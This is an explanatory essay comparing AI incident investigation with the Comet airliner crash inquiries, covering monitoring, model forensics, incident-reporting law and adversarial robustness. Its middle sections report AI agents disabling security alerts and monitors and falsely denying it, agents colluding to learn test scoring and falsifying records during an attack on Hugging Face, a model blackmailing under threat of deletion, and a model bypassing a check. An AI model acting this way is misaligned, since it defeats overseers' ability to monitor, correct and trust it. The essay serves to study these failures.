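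A database of this kind shows which types of failure journalists have reported, and developers can use it to find cases worth examining. It cannot be used to calculate the rate of failure, because it does not record how often people use AI. The number of entries depends on how often people use AI, how often it fails, how likely someone is to notice, and how likely a failure is to reach the news. If the first three stay the same and failures become twice as likely to reach the news, the number of entries doubles. Aviation authorities can calculate a rate because they count flights as well as crashes. In 1954, anyone could divide the number of Comets lost by the 25,000 hours they had flown.

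The entries also contain little about causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) argues that to explain what an agent did, investigators need its activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and details of the tools it was using. The paper recommends that developers keep this material and provide it to investigators on request. News stories seldom contain any of it, so readers usually cannot tell whether two similar failures had the same cause. The most serious gap is failures that never became news. No database built on press reports could have listed the Medicare breach in July or August, when nobody outside OpenAI knew of it.

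### Slow harm and hidden faults

Some AI failures produce no event recognisable as an accident. An American health care model underestimated the needs of Black patients, but each patient's score looked reasonable by itself. The pattern became visible only when someone compared a large number of patients.

Detecting a harm can require data on a very large number of people. Suppose that a chatbot raises the yearly rate of some illness among its users from 100 to 110 cases per 100,000. Among 1,000 users, the expected number of cases would rise from 1 to 1.1 a year, a difference nobody could notice. For the extra cases to be three times as large as the usual random variation, a researcher would have to compare about 1.9 million users with as many similar non-users. According to OpenAI, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week in April 2025. The same increase among them would mean 50,000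 extra cases a year. Two crashes revealed the Comet's defect, but this harm could affect far more people without causing any event like a crash.

Developers are best placed to find scattered faults because they have the records of users' conversations. OpenAI has described using AI models to review millions of these conversations. Those in which the user's mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain breaches of the company's rules for its models, and users seemed unable to notice some of the faults. Worsening mood is a useful but weak signal. If it occurred in 5 per cent of conversations, and these were twice as likely as the others to contain a breach, reading all of that 5 per cent would uncover only about a tenth of the breaches.

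John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) that ordinary ways of correcting faults can make the remaining ones harder to find. Engineers usually try a design, see what goes wrong, fix it and try again. Wentworth expects people to survive advanced AI if this process works, so he concentrates on the ways it could fail. In his main example, a software executive pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop their programs from sending error messages, so the executive sees fewer problems even though customers have as many as before.

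Wentworth thinks that training on human feedback does the same, because it rewards whatever looks good to raters. Suppose a model makes 1,000 errors a week, half of them obvious to raters and half invisible. If training removes 90 per cent of the obvious errors and none of the others, raters see errors fall from 500 to 50, while the true total falls only from 1,000 to 550. Wentworth goes further and expects training to select for mistakes in exactly the places where people fail to look.

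OpenAI's agents provide some evidence for the mechanism. Forlini quotes Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, who thinks earlier training probably rewarded successful cheating. If the scoring program does not detect the cheating, he argues, the model is rewarded and becomes more likely to cheat again. The GPT-4o update fits the mechanism less well. As Wentworth would predict, user approval pushed the model towards a fault that approval ratings could not detect. But the same users exposed the fault within days, so the feedback seems to have hidden it only from the company's measurements.

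Wentworth also discusses harm that takes too long to appear. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and a laboratory test would have had to run for decades on a large scale to reveal how it harmed people. Metal fatigue is slow too, but the RAE could speed it up in the tank because fatigue depends mainly on the number of cycles and hardly at all on the time between them. Nobody has a similar way to compress ten years of people's reliance on chatbots into a few months. Accidents are therefore a poor way to discover slow or scattered harm, and a better parallel is public health, where researchers find dangers by comparing populations.

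### Decker and Alexander on learning from crashes

Nicholas Decker, who blogs about economics, sees aviation's history of correcting faults as grounds for optimism about AI. In *AI Alignment is the Default* (2026), he opposes a proposal to pause AI development once AI reaches a high level of ability, while researchers work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. He writes that no grand theory explains why aircraft crash, and that engineers fix one problem after another. For example, if metal fatigue in an engine causes a crash, regulators require engine inspections. He adds that engineers can also make improvements before a crash happens, by testing, building in redundancy and monitoring for anything unusual. But he says they cannot prevent crashes of a machine that does not exist yet, such as a flying saucer.

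Decker does not mention the Comet, whose history supports only half of his argument. No theorist predicted that the cabin would fail at its openings, and engineers learned this from real aircraft. But after the Elba crash, BOAC and de Havilland fixed one suspected problem after another, and this did not prevent the Naples crash. The repair that worked was based on a general relation between stress and fatigue life, which justified lowering the stress in the whole cabin.

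A commenter on Decker's essay objects that he misdescribes the proposal. Its supporters want to slow down once quite capable systems exist and study them directly, so they agree with him that theory has to be informed by real systems. The disagreement is then about how much time to allow for that study. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* warns that markets and institutions adapt more slowly than AI advances. The Comet's redesign took about four years, and BOAC ran no Comet services until the new aircraft was ready. AI companies release new models every few months and rarely stop selling the old ones while they investigate failures.

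The blogger Scott Alexander replied to Decker with a story in which Decker falls into Hell, where slow-witted demons put him to work and beat him whenever he makes a mistake or tries to escape. He soon stops doing either. The demons then plan to make a million copies of him, give them superhuman strength and keep control by the same method, since it has worked so far. Alexander asks why Decker would trust a plan for controlling AI when it would plainly fail on Decker himself.

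Alexander expects Decker to answer that AI systems, like aircraft, make random errors and do not want to escape. He responds with the example of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By his account, hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part to find out how a test they were taking would be scored, and some falsified records of their own actions. Aircraft in a wind tunnel do not work together to deceive the people testing them. He also argues that rewarding a model for high scores while punishing it when it is caught cheating may teach it to avoid being caught.

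The story illustrates well that past success in correcting a weak system is little evidence about a system strong enough to resist correction. It is less persuasive as a prediction, because its captive has a settled wish to escape, and the dispute is about whether AI models have anything similar. Alexander himself places AI somewhere between aircraft and people, and acknowledges that the agents took few steps to hide from humans. He also cites research suggesting that bad habits from this kind of training do not immediately spread to very different situations.

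Accident investigation depends on the assumption that removing one fault does not change how the others appear. This held for the Comet, whose remaining faults were as easy to find after each fix as before. A model that adjusts to its tests breaks the assumption, even without a wish to escape, because removing the faults that tests detect can change how the remaining ones appear. The only answer in Decker's essay is to use other AI systems as monitors. OpenAI's inconsistent grader shows that such monitors can miss misconduct, but not that better ones would.

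### Failures too large to learn from afterwards

Learning from accidents is acceptable only if people survive to learn from them. Engineers could study the wreckage after the Comet crashes, but if an AI system permanently took control from its developers, nobody would be able to investigate the failure.

Engineers sometimes build things that have to work the first time. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how. Its author's former colleagues at an engineering firm built an instrument for the Parker Solar Probe, a spacecraft that flies through the Sun's outer atmosphere. They could not test the instrument in that environment beforehand, but it worked. Such teams know exactly what the device must do and in what conditions. They have detailed models that predict its performance from the properties of its parts,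 and they use each test to collect measurements that might contradict those models.

By that standard, de Havilland's test of the nose section would have been weak even if pre-loading had not distorted the result. The company mainly learned how long the section lasted and had few strain gauge readings to compare with its calculations.

The post's author doubts that anyone can yet apply these methods to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Nobody could write a specification for an AI that founds and runs an innovative company, because its value lies in doing things nobody has thought of. The author still considers the methods a bare minimum, because such systems must behave well the first time they have a chance to seize power irreversibly. Gradual progress does not remove the difficulty, just as fears that a large bomb might ignite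 the atmosphere would not be resolved by setting off one a tenth the size.

Some readers thought this was the wrong standard. One suggested making AI highly reliable at much narrower tasks first, as car makers improve vehicles without solving every problem that traffic causes. The author replied that a car proven on a warm, dry indoor track may still fail at speed in cold rain. Another reader pointed out that a data centre would run many AI systems at once, so engineers could use some to check others and tolerate a few failures. That would help if the systems failed independently, but identical copies of a model share the same weaknesses.

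Smaller failures can still provide warnings, and the incidents of 2026 have already led OpenAI to change how it tests agents. A warning's value depends on whether the larger failure would arise in the same way. Shortly before BOAC resumed its Comet flights, engineers had a warning about fatigue from cracks in the prototype's wing. They took it seriously, but it led them to worry about the wing rather than the cabin, where the fatal fatigue failure occurred.

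## Can the cause of an AI failure be settled as firmly?

A warning helps only if people work out what caused it. BOAC resumed its Comet flights in March 1954 without knowing what had happened off Elba. The RAE later made a firm finding about the Elba aircraft by combining tests with evidence from the wreckage. It tested a nearly identical aircraft in the tank, and the cabin failed under loads close to those of normal flight. Marks on the Elba wreckage showed that the cabin had burst before the wing broke. Investigators also used the recovered parts to rule out other causes, such as fire and engine failure.

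People who investigate AI failures have better material than the RAE in some of these respects and much worse in others.

### Copies and repetition

The tank aircraft lasted more than twice as many cycles as the Elba aircraft, so Percy Walker had to argue that scatter could account for the gap. An AI developer can avoid that argument by testing the same weights that failed. If it also saved the model's input, it can rerun the same situation thousands of times and change one detail to see what difference it makes. The RAE took weeks to break one cabin, and it could never repeat the Elba aircraft's last flight with one detail changed.

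The essay *If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls this kind of investigation model forensics. In one of its examples, researchers put Claude Opus 4.1 in a staged scenario where it faced deletion, and it blackmailed people in 86 per cent of runs. The prompt told the model to analyse what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Without that instruction, the rate fell to 18 per cent. Someone who had read only one transcript could easily have attributed the blackmail to a wish to survive.

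A rare failure is harder to reproduce, because chance affects what a model does on each run. Suppose an agent does harm only after three unlikely choices in a row, each with a 5 per cent chance. If an investigator starts each run from the beginning of the task, the failure happens on average once in 8,000 runs, and the investigator needs about 24,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it once. If the developer saved everything up to the last choice, the investigator can start each run from there. The failure then happens on average once in 20 runs, and about 59 runs are enough.

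Investigators therefore need good records to repeat a run easily. According to the essay, these must include at least the full message history and a copy of the files the agent was working on. Even that may not be enough if the agent used live websites, which may have changed since. Investigators can have another model imitate the websites' replies, but the agent's environment is then only similar to the original. The RAE accepted a comparable compromise when it left engine vibration out of the tank test. Outsiders usually have far less to work with because, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* notes, most incident reports rely on public information.

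The software around a model also keeps changing, which can hide a fault from the people looking for it. In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had become forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces this to a change made on 26 March. The program was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour, but a bug made it do so at every turn for the rest of the session. Anthropic's engineers could not reproduce the problem at first, because two unrelated experiments hid it in the versions they used. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. The nose section that De Havilland tested had misled its engineers in a similar way, because it differed from the aircraft that customers flew.

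Several causes can also act together. Two other changes harmed Claude Code during the same seven weeks, so the complaints did not show which change was responsible. One was an instruction to keep answers short, which, combined with other changes to the prompt, made the model's code worse. Engineers identified it by removing lines from the prompt and running a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3 per cent drop.

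Removing one condition at a time can mislead investigators when a failure requires two, because removing either one stops the failure and so each can look like the whole cause. The Elba cabin may have been such a case, because it had high stress around its openings and perhaps a local flaw. Professor Murphy's advice to lower the stress was a judgement about what engineers could best change, and investigators of AI failures will have to make similar judgements.

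### Written reasoning as evidence

The RAE used scratches and traces of paint to work out the order in which the Elba aircraft had broken up. A complete log of an agent's work is better evidence of order, because it lists every command with the time. It often also includes the reasoning the model wrote before it acted, which has no equivalent in wreckage.

But a model's written reasoning is weaker evidence of cause than the Comet's wreckage. Cabin paint on the wing meant that a piece of the cabin had struck it, whereas a model can write reasoning that has little to do with what drove its action. The essay on model forensics treats written reasoning mainly as a source of explanations to test. It adds that if future models stopped reasoning in readable text, investigators would no longer know which questions to ask.

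Rival explanations are harder still to eliminate. The possible causes of the Comet crashes were physical processes that leave different traces. For AI failures, the essay separates mistakes, where the model did harm without realising it, from misalignment, where it knew it was going against the user's intent and went ahead. Most researchers define misalignment more broadly. The same act can fit many motives, including some that would not occur to a person. When Claude Opus 4.5 received search results containing planted defamatory claims about Anthropic, it made up different results. This looked like deception, but Anthropic concluded that the model had taken the planted text for an attack and was ignoring it, as it had been trained to do.

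The essay lists ten cases that looked sinister but turned out to have more innocent explanations. The cases were chosen to make that point, so the list does not show how often suspicion is justified.

One case study shows how an investigator can test motives. Researchers asked Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, to add an automatic error check to a software library and then save a small file to the project. The library already contained so many errors that the new check blocked the file. In 13 per cent of runs, the model violated its instructions by bypassing the check instead of fixing the errors. Its reasoning often included remarks about how much work it would take to fix them.

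The model cheated less when there were fewer errors, as expected if it was avoiding work. If it had misunderstood the task, it should sometimes have advised leaving the errors alone when the researchers described the situation as someone else's, but it never did. The researchers then let the model choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, and it did not choose narrower reviews after cheating. They concluded that the laziness was real and found no substantial evidence of misalignment.

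These tests could have contradicted the explanation, as de Havilland's experiment with the swinging engine could have. The last test is the weak point, because a model that recognised the review as a test might have avoided hiding anything. The researchers acknowledge that they could easily be wrong.

### Three faults in the software that runs Claude

The best example of a settled case dates from August 2025, when some users of Anthropic's Claude models began to report worse answers. The company eventually found three separate faults, none involving a model's motives, and described them in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025).

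| Fault | Began | What went wrong | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 5 August | Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts | New routing from 4 September |
| Stray characters | 25 August | A wrong setting put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers and obvious errors into code | Setting reversed on 2 September |
| Word selection | 25 August | The software sometimes discarded the likeliest next word | Change withdrawn on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and on 12 September for Opus 3 |

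The early complaints looked like normal variation in user feedback. The routing fault affected only 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread work among its servers increased the share, which peaked at 16 per cent in one hour on 31 August. A user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again, so some people had repeated trouble while others noticed nothing. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with the change, which seemed harmless.

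The company's tests did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, so the engineers often could not examine the faulty answers.

The word selection fault shows how a correct diagnosis can mislead. To write each word, Claude calculates a probability for every candidate and then picks at random from the likely ones. In December 2024, engineers added a workaround after finding that the most likely word occasionally vanished from the list. They later traced the problem to rounding. Parts of the calculation used 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips, had converted other parts to the more precise 32-bit format. Between 0.25 and 0.5, 16-bit numbers of this type come in steps of about 0.002, so probabilities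 of 0.400 and 0.401 round to the same value. Two words could therefore be tied in one part of the program but not in another.

In August 2025 the engineers corrected the rounding and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding an error in a fast method of finding the most likely words, which returned completely wrong results under some conditions. The Abell Committee had made a similar mistake when it assumed that fixing every suspected fault would remove the cause of the Elba crash.

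This error was hard to catch because, unlike a crack in an aircraft cabin, it came and went depending on which calculations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on. The decisive evidence was a short program that reproduced the error on TPUs, Google's AI chips, but gave correct results on ordinary processors, according to Anthropic. The company sent the program to the engineers who had developed the method, then switched to an exact method and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

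The finding was not equally firm for every model. Anthropic confirmed the word selection fault in Haiku 3.5. For Opus 3 it relied on user reports that matched the fault. It could not reproduce the fault in Sonnet 4 but withdrew the change there too as a precaution. Similarly, the RAE had direct evidence for the Comet lost off Elba but relied mostly on similarity to explain the one lost off Naples. Anthropic also announced success too early. Its status notices, *Model output quality* (2025), described the fault as resolved on 9 September, three days before adding that it affected Opus 3.

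Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on the systems customers use. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who was surprised by the apparent lack of unit tests, which are small automatic checks that engineers run whenever they change the code. He pointed out that the short program only printed its results, so it could demonstrate the error but would not automatically detect it if it returned.

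All three faults were in the software that ran Claude, not in anything Claude had learned. That made the case much like an ordinary engineering investigation, because people had written the software for a known purpose and an engineer could compare what it did with what it should have done. A method for finding the likeliest words has a right answer, but nobody can write one down in the same way for every decision an agent makes.

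### Two failures without an explanation

In October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which its agents had weakened the systems that monitor them for misbehaviour. Both agents were doing routine programming work inside the company. On 3 October one agent switched off automatic alerts to the security team. In the other case, discovered three days later, an agent removed a program's connection to its monitor and then told the user it had not.

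OpenAI knew what the agents had done and what they had written beforehand. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that both agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards, then treated ordinary instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI said the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence but that it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation". The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that the company had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring. OpenAI had also seen several other cases of agents launching software with the monitoring off.

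The right fix depends on which explanation is correct. If the agents were confused, clearer instructions and a rule requiring human approval might be enough. If they wanted to avoid monitoring, they could look for a way round the rule, so the company would need stronger and more expensive controls.

An earlier experiment suggests one way to investigate. Some models disabled a shutdown mechanism while solving mathematics problems, even though they had been told to allow the shutdown. They stopped doing this when researchers made it clear that the shutdown instruction took priority. If OpenAI's agents likewise left monitors alone whenever their instructions were clear, confusion would become the more likely explanation.

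It would not become certain, because an agent that wanted to evade monitoring might also obey a clear order while someone was likely to check. The false denial needs its own explanation. The agent may have been trying to hide what it had done, or it may have described its work carelessly. Repeating the failure thousands of times would show how often each behavior occurs, but that alone would not show whether the agent was hiding something or being careless.

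The RAE could connect the burst cabin to a general law of fatigue, and Anthropic could connect bad answers to a specific error in a program. OpenAI has no comparable theory of how training produces an agent's choices, so the difference between its case and Anthropic's is not only one of effort. Anthropic also called aligning models "unsettled science" when writing about security incidents its own models had caused.

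### Who investigates

Both de Havilland, the Comet's maker, and the RAE, a state laboratory with its own specialists, investigated the crashes. The RAE had the wreckage, a complete aircraft to test and a minister's support. It answered to the Minister of Supply, whose predecessor had ordered Comets in 1947, so it was not wholly independent. But de Havilland did not control the RAE's work or decide what it could publish. Lord Cohen then examined the evidence in public, where Walter Tye and Bruno Jablonsky could challenge it.

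AI developers mostly investigate themselves. This mattered fairly little for the Claude faults because Google's engineers could run the short program, although outsiders had to take Anthropic's word for figures such as the 16 per cent. It matters more when investigators could find that their own company's product is dangerous.

Some outsiders helped investigate the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face itself did much of the early work and found that the agents had carried out about 17,600 actions over two and a half days. OpenAI didn't realise that its own models were responsible until at least a week after they began to misbehave, and by then Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI. These details come from The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

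OpenAI published the results of its internal investigation on 26 August, alongside reports from two outside research organisations (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) wrote one of the outside reports, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, after spending a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. They state that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. OpenAI could have refused, and its openness was valuable, but the investigators had much less access than the RAE because they depended on the consent of the company they were investigating.

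METR, which employs two of the three, has set out what a full investigation would need. Investigators should be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar episodes. Ideally, the developer would also retrain a model without certain data to see whether the behaviour went away. Researchers have done experiments of this kind on emergent misalignment, but only by repeating short periods of fine-tuning. Repeating a leading model's full training would cost far more. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

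### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Act defines these as events that lead to grave harm, such as a death or serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or to a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines of two to 15 days. The Commission can also demand documents, evaluate a model and appoint independent experts to help, which gives it some of the powers of an accident investigator.

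Another part of the Act covers high-risk systems, such as those employers use to choose staff. Once those rules apply, a company that has a serious incident must investigate it. Before informing the authorities, the company must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes. This is close to the aviation practice of preserving wreckage.

It is less clear how well the Act covers failures inside AI companies, where most of the 2026 incidents began. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) cites research concluding that the Act applies, with narrow exceptions, to systems used only within a company, but adds that the practical details are undeveloped. Even if the Act applies, an agent switching off a monitor would probably not count as a serious incident if it did no further damage.

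The United States has no general federal law on reporting AI incidents. A 2023 presidential order required developers to report on their largest training runs, but Ansari lists it as revoked. Some states have passed their own laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, and to tell an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour limit, starting in January 2027.

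California's definition includes a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, which sounds like OpenAI's second case. But the behaviour must also show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage. Whether an agent's false denial shows such a risk depends largely on why the agent made it, so the duty to report can depend on an explanation that nobody has found yet.

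### An accident investigator for AI

After the attack on Hugging Face, several groups called for an investigation that OpenAI did not control. MacKenzie's *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident* describes a letter asking the federal government to open one with help from independent auditors. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) reports that Alabama began an official investigation.

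Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want a permanent federal body to investigate AI failures. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* reports their argument that no American agency has both the authority and the expertise to do this. Their model is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States and can compel people to provide evidence. Aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records for it. The blogger mhsu2112 prefers to reach the same goal in stages, starting with a common report format, then independent reviews of severe incidents, and later formal investigating bodies.

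Companies may object that such a body would expose trade secrets and burden them with overlapping inquiries. Arnold and Llerena propose that investigations open only after clearly defined events and stay within the incident. They also propose legal protection for some confidential information and priority for one agency. These limits address much of the objection, though defining the events too narrowly could exclude the ambiguous early cases that investigators most need to study.

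A second objection is that governments lack the necessary skills. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn against relying entirely on governments for technical expertise and speed. They also reject leaving companies to check "their own homework", and propose private auditors with access to confidential information. Private auditors have a conflict of interest if the companies they examine pay them, so Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing financial ties and researching other ways to pay auditors. They define four levels of assurance and consider the upper two not yet feasible. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level.

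An investigation's purpose also affects how firmly it can settle the cause. According to mhsu2112, the NTSB puts understanding before blame. A state attorney general has to ask whether someone broke the law, and engineers may say less to a prosecutor than to an accident investigator. Lord Cohen had to consider both cause and negligence, so one inquiry can address both, but de Havilland and BOAC had already accepted the RAE's explanation of the Elba crash.

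Better access would not have produced a theory of why OpenAI's agents weakened their monitors, but an independent body could still help in such cases by making companies keep the exact weights, transcripts and files. Decades after the Elba crash, Withey examined a replica of the broken metal and estimated how the crack had grown. A future investigator who understands models better could reopen the October cases in the same way, if OpenAI has kept the evidence.

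## Is there a lasting repair for AI failures?

Finding the cause of a failure does not guarantee a lasting repair. De Havilland made a lasting repair to the Comet by lowering the stress throughout the cabin, as Professor Murphy had advised. This protected even the rivet holes that nobody had inspected. Drilling a hole at the end of a crack had dealt with only that crack. An equally general repair to a model would have to work on inputs its developers had never thought of.

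Researchers have tried hardest to find a lasting repair for adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a model get them wrong. They have been able to produce this failure at will since 2013, so they have had more than a decade to look for a repair.

### How a tiny change causes an error

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues studied neural networks that sort images into categories. They could make every network they tried misclassify any image they chose by changing the image so little that people could hardly see the difference. In one set of examples, a leading network labelled every altered picture "ostrich".

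Random changes did far less harm than chosen ones. One small network for reading handwritten digits misread every image after chosen changes of about 0.058 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, but none after random noise of 0.1. Images altered to fool one network also fooled others, at rates from 2 to 87 per cent depending on the pair, and some fooled networks trained on entirely different images. The weakness was therefore more like a fault in an aircraft type than damage to a single aircraft.

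A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simple explanation, which is easiest to follow in a linear model. Such a model multiplies each number in the input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose the model distinguishes 7s from 3s in images of 1,000 pixels, and a positive score means 7. Every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1. An image of a 7 gets a score of 3, which the standard formula converts to 95 per cent confidence.

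If we darken each pixel by 0.05 where its weight is positive and brighten it by 0.05 where its weight is negative, each change lowers the score by only 0.005, but all 1,000 together lower it by 5. The score falls from 3 to −2, and the model now assigns an 88 per cent probability to the 7 being a 3.

In general the score moves by ε × m × n, where ε is the change to each pixel, m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixels. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. In this example they would typically move the score by about 0.16, so a tester who tried only random noise would think the model very reliable.

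When Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a real linear model, its error rate at telling 3s from 7s rose from 1.6 to 99 per cent. They changed the pixels by 0.25, which is visible but leaves the digits easy to read. Neural networks are not linear, but the same kind of change fooled them too. Designers build them largely from parts that behave almost linearly, because these are easier to train. A 2026 theory paper on one common type of image network is titled *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*.

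In the formula, the equivalent of thicker skin would be smaller weights. Halving every weight doesn't help, because it halves both the original score of 3 and the change of 5. A penalty on large weights during training can help, because it also alters how the model spreads its weights across the image. In tests by Szegedy and colleagues, a linear digit classifier with a weak penalty got 7.4 per cent of ordinary images wrong, and changes averaging 0.062 were enough to make it get every image wrong. With a penalty 10,000 times as strong, the changes had to average 0.14, but the model got 20 per cent of ordinary images wrong. An airliner could tolerate the drawbacks of thicker skin, but a digit reader with that error rate could not have been sold.

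### Adversarial training and its price

The main defence is adversarial training, which trains the model on altered images as well as the originals. At each step, the computer finds the small change to an image that would raise the loss most and makes that change. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the average of the losses on the original and altered images, both labelled correctly. Because the weights keep changing, the computer has to produce new altered images throughout training.

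In the first practical trial, by Goodfellow and colleagues, the error rate on altered digits fell from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. Training on random noise instead left the error rate between 86 and 91 per cent. The network trained on altered digits also did slightly better on ordinary ones, but when an altered digit fooled it, it was still 81 per cent confident on average in the wrong answer.

Photographs have proved harder. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, a public ranking that tests each model with the same standard attacks. The most robust model on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, got 75.28 per cent right when the attacks could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of the brightness range, or about 3 per cent. Ordinary models get almost none right under such attacks, so this is a large improvement, but the model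 still got about one photograph in four wrong.

The same model classified 93.6 per cent of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with 99.5 per cent for the best ordinary model, so it made nearly thirteen times as many mistakes. Some of that gap comes from differences in design, so Bunzel also compared each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design. The table gives averages for three of the four groups he studied. CIFAR-100 has 100 categories, and ImageNet has larger and more varied photographs.

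| Test | Largest change to a pixel | Right on ordinary images | Right under attack | Ordinary accuracy lost, against a similar design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

Whether the repair is worth this side effect depends on how often attacks happen. If an ordinary model gets 99.5 per cent of normal images right and every attacked image wrong, the most robust CIFAR-10 model gives more right answers overall only when attackers have altered more than about 7 per cent of the images. The trade makes little sense for a program that sorts holiday photographs, but a bank might accept it even if attacks were much rarer, because an error that a thief has chosen can cost far more than a random one.

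The protection is also narrow. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, cites tests of 16 models against nine types of attack, in which accuracy under the worst attack could fall below that of random guessing. It also reports that a standard set of attacks, applied to more than 50 defended models, often gave accuracies over 10 percentage points lower than their developers had reported. Like de Havilland's nose section, these models had passed tests that were too easy.

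None of the CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel lists dates from later than 2024. Progress may have slowed, or researchers may have moved on to language models. Some are still looking for a different approach, as the title of *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) indicates. Adversarial training does more than drilling a hole at the end of a crack, because it protects against altered images that nobody has seen before. But it protects only against the kinds and sizes of change that the training covered, and not reliably even then, whereas lower stress in a cabin wall makes any flaw there less dangerous.

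### Waymo's school bus recall

Waymo's driverless taxis give a better idea of how repairs work in practice. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs them in several American cities. Texas drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm extended. In autumn 2025 Waymo's cars began driving past such buses, and on 17 October the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation.

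Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars already had a feature for getting out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After the release, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on. Waymo did not state how much of the prediction method had been learned from data, so the fault may be only partly a model failure.

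An improvement to one part of the software had exposed a fault in another, much as Anthropic's correction of a rounding problem exposed the error in how Claude selected words. Waymo dates the first known case to 22 September. Its engineers identified the behaviour in October and had updated all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November. The company knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions.

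The violations continued. The Austin school district had counted 19 by late November, and School Bus Fleet, a trade magazine, reports that five came after Waymo's assurance on 5 November that an update was in place. Those five prove little about the repair, because Waymo did not finish installing it on every car until 17 November. Later violations are stronger evidence. The district reported another violation on 1 December, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* reports one on 25 March 2026.

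*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) preliminary findings on one of these cases. On the morning of 12 January, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a stationary school bus. The car's software then sent a human assistant in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past with the stop arms still out. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus.

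The recall was supposed to prevent this outcome, but the cause appears to have been different. The November update dealt with cars that moved off because they had calculated that they were in the way, but it could not correct a person who misread the scene. BOAC's modifications after the Elba crash likewise could not prevent failures from causes they did not address.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the repair was adequate and what had caused the later incidents. Most of the known incidents happened after Waymo finished the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). This is weaker evidence against the repair than it may seem, because the cars had run the faulty release widely for only about two months before the update was complete, while incidents could accumulate for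 almost a year afterward. For example, if there had been 20 incidents in the first two months and 30 in the next ten, most would have come after the repair even though the monthly rate had fallen from ten to three.

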